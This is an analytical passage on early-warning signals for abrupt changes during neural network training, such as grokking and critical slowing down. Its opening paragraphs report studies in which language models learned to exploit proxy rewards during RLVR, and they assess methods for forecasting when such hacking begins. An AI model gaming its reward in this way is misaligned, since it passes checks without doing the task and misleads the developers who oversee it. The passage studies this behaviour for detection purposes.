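Researchers have measured similar takeovers in language models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment in which a model can earn the proxy reward without solving the problem. Of eight off-the-shelf models, two learned to do so during RLVR. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on another model's outputs, which primed them to hack, and repeated RLVR. The primed models still started with hacking rates near zero, but most learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. In two of them, with 7 and 8 billion weights, the rate peaked between 80 and 90 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

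A starting rate of "nearly zero" evidently doesn't distinguish the models that will hack from those that won't. The two-answer law suggests one reason. If a model hacks in 0.1 per cent of its answers, a sample of 200 contains no hacks 82 per cent of the time, and at 0.01 per cent it contains none 98 per cent of the time. The developer would usually record zero in both cases, yet the rarer behaviour takes about ten times as long to reach half of all answers. Another possible reason is that some models have no tendency towards the hack that training could amplify.

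*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the onset of hacking before the run begins. It defines the onset as the first training step where at least half of the sampled answers involve hacking, which is the halfway point of the softmax example. Earlier work had found that the initial frequency of hacking helps predict the onset but that training dynamics also matter, so the method simulates how hacking would spread. In experiments on coding tasks, the median error was 11.3 per cent of the true onset. Predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85 across training recipes, and the forecasts also generalised reasonably well to new model sizes, learning rates, curricula and numbers of sampled answers.

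This is the best result so far on forecasting an abrupt change in a language model's behaviour. The median error of 11.3 per cent is about 45 steps for an onset at step 400, and half of the errors were larger. The method predicts when a hack that researchers can already recognise and count will become common. It helps much less with a loophole that nobody has thought to look for, which was the developer's worry at the start.

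A signal that didn't depend on recognising the hack would be more valuable. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the weight updates at steps 20 and 80, using a similarity score where 1 means perfect agreement. The average similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. This would fit the idea that a new source of reward moves the weights in a different direction. But the developer can't compute the similarity until step 80, when the hacking may already be obvious, so the comparison doesn't establish that the signal gives any advance warning.

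### Slowing down before a transition

Ecologists and physicists have looked for warnings that do not require knowing what is about to change. The best known is critical slowing down. The single weight from the discussion of fluctuations, with a restoring force of strength $k$ and noise of strength $T$, has a variance of $T/k$, and its values one step apart have a correlation of $e^{-k}$. As the system approaches a point where its current state becomes unstable, $k$ shrinks towards zero. When $k$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance rises fivefold, the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90, and the time constant for recovering from a push rises from 2 steps to 10. A developer could in principle see these numbers rise before the system's behaviour visibly changes.

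*Learning from the past* (2024) traces the use of variance and correlation as general warning signals to a 2009 proposal by Scheffer and colleagues, and lists ways these signals can fail. The record may be too short, too noisy or too unstable in its average behaviour, or the transition may be of a type that involves no gradual loss of stability.

Training runs have most of these problems. If the developer splits a 50-step record into two windows of 25 measurements, the increase in correlation from 0.61 to 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.18, so even this large change is barely distinguishable from chance. Learning-rate schedules also affect the signal, because raising the rate during warm-up makes the weights fluctuate more, which looks like a warning, and lowering it later makes them fluctuate less, which could hide a real one. In directions where training exerts no pull, the weights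 may not fluctuate at all. The softmax example gives no such signal, because the rare behaviour was growing from the start and no stable state broke down.

Critical slowing down has a mixed record as a warning signal in other fields. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, cites studies that found it before episodes of depression and abnormal heart rhythms, but cautions that in noisy biological systems it does not always mean a transition is coming. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports a negative result. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems whose stable region gets narrower and steeper before a transition, so variance and correlation fall while a random jump out of the region becomes more likely. An alarm set to detect rising variance would miss these transitions.

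Language models show some evidence of slowing down, but it comes too late to be a warning. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) measured how long the statistics of generated text take to settle as a model writes. The settling time began to grow around training step 100, at the same stage as the transition. This slowing is in the text a checkpoint produces, so it doesn't show that the weights recover more slowly from a disturbance during training.

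### How often the warnings are wrong

Signals designed for neural networks use more of what the developer can see. Yang's method fits a set of cluster centres to the network's internal activity. If the fitted clusters are wide, the best solution puts every centre at the overall average. Once they are narrow enough, that solution becomes unstable and the centres separate. With $\beta$ for the fitted precision (one divided by the variance of a cluster in each direction), this happens at

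$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activity in any direction. The developer tracks the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, which requires no labels.

Yang tested the ratio on an image network that learns without labels, comparing a healthy run of 50 epochs (passes through the data) with altered ones. One alteration removed a safeguard against degenerate solutions, and another used much smaller batches. In both, the ratio differed noticeably from the healthy run at epoch 2, whereas a measure of accuracy did not until epoch 10. Final accuracy was about 55 per cent in the healthy run, about 25 per cent without the safeguard, and about 70 per cent with smaller batches. The ratio therefore showed early that a run was different, but not whether it was better or worse.

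The comparison used one seed per condition, and Yang chose the thresholds for "different" after seeing the results. A stricter threshold for the ratio or a looser one for accuracy would shorten the lead. Yang acknowledges both points and leaves the analysis of false alarms to future work. The method also needed a healthy run for comparison, which the developer of a new, very large model may not have.

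The grokking runs give a rough idea of the false-alarm rate in one setting. In the main comparison of five configurations with three seeds each, the ratio passed 1 within 60 steps in all 15 runs. Twelve runs later generalised. The other three, which had no weight decay, had not generalised by step 50,000 and ended with the highest ratios. As a warning of grokking, the crossing was therefore correct in 12 runs and a false alarm in all three that did not generalise. Yang proposes combining the ratio with the weight decay to predict the outcome, but in these runs the weight decay alone separates the two groups.

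A record can also become informative quite suddenly. In another experiment, Yang trained sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activity into separate features, for 20,000 steps and scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech. Before step 200, a feature's score had no detectable relation to its final score. By step 1,000, the rank correlation between the two was 0.41, and the top tenth of features at that point ended with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. Step 1,000 is 5 per cent of the way through training, the same fraction as in the running example, and the result held over three seeds.

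Other researchers have looked for signals specific to grokking. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the size of the weights, one of the most widely studied signals, typically changes only at or after the transition. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a more promising signal from earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. The loss surface became 10 to 1,000 times as curved in directions at right angles to the main path of the weights, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Blocking movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not speed it up. The curvature therefore probably accompanies grokking but is not enough to cause it.

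*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports the most direct test of error rates. The researchers applied their detector to fresh seeds, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and excluded runs that generalised early. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and misses, was about 0.91, compared with about 0.29 for random guessing. The reported lead was 574 steps, with an interval from −226 to 2,426, where a negative lead means the alarm came after the transition. The underlying signal also rose in one run that never generalised.

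These results are good for such a small test, but 17 runs are too few to establish low error rates. Even a detector that caught all 5 grokking runs and raised no alarm in the other 12 could still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to 45 per cent of transitions and raise false alarms in up to 22 per cent of healthy runs. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, a developer would need about 300 healthy runs without a single alarm, which is feasible for modular arithmetic but not for frontier models.

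For ordinary training runs, the closest evidence is the failure forecasts that Zhao and colleagues collected. Even the best forecasts were only modestly better than chance when made a tenth of the run's length before the failure.

How much a developer should trust an alarm also depends on how common the transitions are. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of runs without one. About three in four alarms are genuine if 29 per cent of runs have a transition, as in the grokking test, but only about one in seven if 2 per cent do.
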